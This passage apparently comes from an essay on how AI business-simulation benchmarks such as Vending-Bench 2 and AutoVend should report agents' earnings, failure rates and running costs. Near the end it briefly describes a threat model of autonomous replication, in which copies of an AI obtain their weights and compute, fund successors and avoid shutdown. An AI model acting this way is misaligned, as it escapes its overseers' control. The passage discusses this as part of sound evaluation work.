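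Almost everyone would choose the second process, but the first has the higher average growth rate. The growth rate uses the logarithm of wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Doctor and colleagues made the second process's rare loss so extreme that it outweighed everything else in the average. They add that people also care about what they can spend along the way.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) also interprets Peters as recommending that people maximise growth, and argues that he never defines the problem he is trying to solve. Peters replied to Doctor and colleagues in the same journal, in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020).

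The critics are right that a growth rate can't determine what everyone should choose. For the narrower task of predicting what will happen to an agent that reinvests, Kelly's calculation requires no assumption about what the agent or its owner wants. The number of rounds still matters, because the rare disaster in the economists' example almost certainly won't happen in three rounds but almost certainly will in 100,000.

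The geometric mean on Andon Labs' leaderboard has the same strength and weakness as a growth rate. A single ruined run reduces it to zero, which is reasonable for an agent that will stake all its money year after year with nobody to replace what it loses, but misleading if the owner can put in another $500.

### What a few runs can show about ruin

The worst run depends on how many times researchers repeat the test, although it seems to measure the risk that matters to a single agent. The table shows this dependence for an invented model whose final balances follow a bell curve with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. The last two columns apply to any kind of failure if the runs are independent.

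| Runs | Average worst balance | Chance of missing a 10% failure | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8,300 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | $7,700 | 35% | 26% |
| 24 | $7,100 | 8% | 12% |
| 59 | $6,500 | 0.2% | 5% |

The worst run, shown in the second column, gets lower as runs are added, although the model stays the same. A company that runs the test many times will therefore tend to report a lower worst run than a company that stops at five. To avoid this, researchers could report the tenth percentile, the balance that 90% of runs exceed. It settles near its true value as they add runs, although five runs are too few to estimate it.

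If a model fails in 10% of runs, the chance that five runs all succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The last column gives a 95% upper bound. After *n* runs without a failure, this is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of having no failures. *CEO Arena*, with 24 results per competitor, can rule out bankruptcy rates above about 12% for those that never went bankrupt. That limit is slightly too low, because the results share three seeds and many of the same rivals.

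All 15 *AutoVend* runs by Shi and colleagues made money, but with only three runs per model, the upper bound on any one model's chance of failing to make money is 63%. Combining the 15 runs would lower the bound to 18%, but only for the average across the five models, so a buyer who plans to use one model still has only three relevant runs.

Even a low failure rate adds up over time. An agent with a 10% chance of ruin each year has a 35% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 90% for an agent with a 1% chance of ruin each year. Telling these two agents apart takes far more than five runs. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly failure rate is below 1%, researchers would need 299 runs without a failure. At the prices Andon Labs reported in September, those runs would cost about $31,000 for GPT-6 Sol and $242,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

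### How far a simulated business can grow

The examples above assume that an agent can always put more money to use. An agent running a single vending machine can't do this for long. Once the machine is full of the right products at the right prices, the agent has nothing useful to spend extra cash on.

Suppose an agent starts with $500 and earns 20% a week on its money, but its vending machine can't produce more than $300 of profit a week. Its wealth grows exponentially for about six weeks, to roughly $1,500. After that it adds $300 every week and finishes the year with about $15,300. Without the limit, it would finish with $6.6 million. This example is invented, but the $15,300 total is close to GPT-6 Astra's average of $15,514.70 in Vending-Bench 2.

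The $63,000 reference strategy from Andon Labs also earns money at a constant rate. When Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance, extra money barely raised GPT-4o mini's sales. This also suggests that extra money does little to increase earnings, although a weak agent may fail to use it even where it could help.

The agent in *AutoVend* has 20 machines and can't add more. Each holds up to 200 items, and a fully stocked machine sells only about 1.42 times as much as a typical real one under the same conditions. Shi and colleagues found that assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45 in 13 of 15 runs, but they caution that the weather, holidays and stock also differed between the two periods. Some agents also made their own growth more expensive. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its gross profit, but higher warehouse and visit costs used up most of the gain. It once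 paid 35 yuan to send staff back to a campus machine the day after a visit, although the machine had made only 5.14 yuan of gross profit in between.

Online stores leave more room to grow. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money by about 14 in a year with no more than four stores. Shi and colleagues limit a store in *MerchantBench* to 50 products at a time, but an agent can still earn more by switching to expensive goods. Growth can also add financial pressure, as it does in *YC-Bench*, where only 3 of 12 models ended with more money than they started with.

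These limits strengthen the case for the mean. An agent whose machine can't make use of more money is like Kelly's gambler, who bets one dollar a week, because each week's profit adds to the last instead of multiplying it. Ruin is still possible but becomes less likely as cash builds up. Astra's average balance would pay Vending-Bench 2's $2 daily fee for 21 years, so the agent could only go bankrupt by wasting money on stock or other purchases.

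The same limits make the tests poor evidence about runaway growth. The final balance after a year depends mainly on how soon an agent fills its machine profitably and how well it keeps the machine running. Designers could test whether an agent can turn its profits into further growth by letting it buy more machines and charging it realistic prices for the sites. The spread between runs would probably increase, because early differences would have more time to multiply.

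### Earnings and the cost of running the model

An agent accumulates resources only if it earns more than it costs to run. In Vending-Bench 2, the leading models' simulated earnings far exceeded their fees. Over a simulated year, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each gained about 18 times their fees, and GPT-6 Sol gained about 134 times. The actual bills may be lower, because Andon Labs calculates fees without the discount that many providers give for text they have already processed.

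But the simulator also provides free labour. An agent moves goods from storage to the machine with a command, while a real business would have to pay someone to drive there. Daily visits at $25 each would cost $9,125 a year. Astra would still make about $5,100 after its fees, but Opus 5.5 would lose nearly $900. Fewer visits would cost less, though the machine might run out of popular items.

*AutoVend* charges for visits, and Shi and colleagues calculate how much each model's net assets grew per dollar of estimated fees. The table's third column is an estimate, equal to the average gain divided by the figure in the second column.

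| | Average gain (yuan) | Gain per dollar of fees (yuan) | Implied fees per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 269,350 | 1,117 | about $240 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 108,430 | 7,023 | about $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93,920 | 31,010 | about $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63,040 | 3,235 | about $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 51,520 | 1,920 | about $27 |

At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, even GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 160 times its fees. But the simulated earnings are less certain than the fees. Shi and colleagues based demand on sales from real machines, but they made their own assumptions about profit margins and the effect of prices, and did not check the price effect against real data.

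The best model depends on which resource is scarce. For the price of one GPT-6.1 Sol run, an owner could run about 80 copies of DeepSeek. If every copy did as well as the average, they would gain about 7.5 million yuan in total, but they would need 3.2 million yuan in starting cash and 1,600 vending machines. An owner with only 40,000 yuan to invest would do better with GPT-6.1 Sol, which gained almost three times as much as DeepSeek from the same stake.

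The owner could also use the rule-based program, which beat four of the five models and has no model fees. Only GPT-6.1 Sol was worth its fees, earning about 98,000 yuan more than the program for roughly $240. Comparing earnings with fees alone can therefore make an agent look worthwhile when a simple program would do better.

### Different questions need different figures

Backlund and Petersson considered dangerous scenarios in which an AI system needs capital. These could involve one agent or thousands, with or without people to restart them. Whether the mean or the worst run matters more depends on which of these cases a safety researcher is studying.

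If a single success would be enough to cause harm, the best run matters most, because it shows that the model can do the task at all. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Bankruptcies in the other attempts don't make it much safer if each costs only a small stake. Like the worst run, the best run becomes more extreme as researchers add runs, so they should always report it with the number of attempts.

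Mean earnings after running costs are more useful than the worst run when copies of an AI system share what they earn. One example is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without help from its developers. Evaluators of this ability treat earning money as only one part of the task, since the system must also obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and find computers to run them on. If each copy pays for its successors, the number of copies can keep growing only if the average copy earns enough to fund more than one. Such a population could survive frequent failures, provided the copies did not all fail together.

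Business tests measure only part of the ability to accumulate resources. The designers give the agent starting money, a bank account, a storage room and permission to trade. An agent acting without permission would have to obtain the money, account and storage itself and avoid being shut down. A high balance therefore shows that a model can trade profitably once someone has set up a business for it.

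A shop owner who wants to leave one agent unsupervised for a year needs to know how often it avoids bankruptcy and how bad its poor years are. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.5 had a higher average than Claude Opus 4.8 but sometimes went bankrupt, which Opus 4.8 never did. An investor with 100 shops might choose GPT-5.5 for its higher average, although a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Someone with a single shop and no money to start again has good reason to prefer Opus 4.8.

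Backlund and Petersson would consider Vending-Bench solved only when models reached a high net worth and varied little between runs. They also warned that developers who trained models to score well on it might unintentionally improve the ability that safety researchers want to monitor.

Designers could support all of these uses by publishing a few figures together:

- **Every final balance.** With five runs per model this takes one line, and readers can calculate the mean, the median, the best run and the worst run themselves.
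- **The mean and the standard deviation.** The label should name the figure after the ± sign.
- **The number of bankruptcies and other collapses, out of the number of runs.** If there were none, the 95% upper bound shows how little a short clean record can rule out.
- **The tenth percentile.** This is worth reporting once a model has at least 20 runs or so.
- **The average cost of a run.** Model fees should appear separately from any human labour that a real business would need.
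- **The results of an idle agent and a simple program in the same market.**
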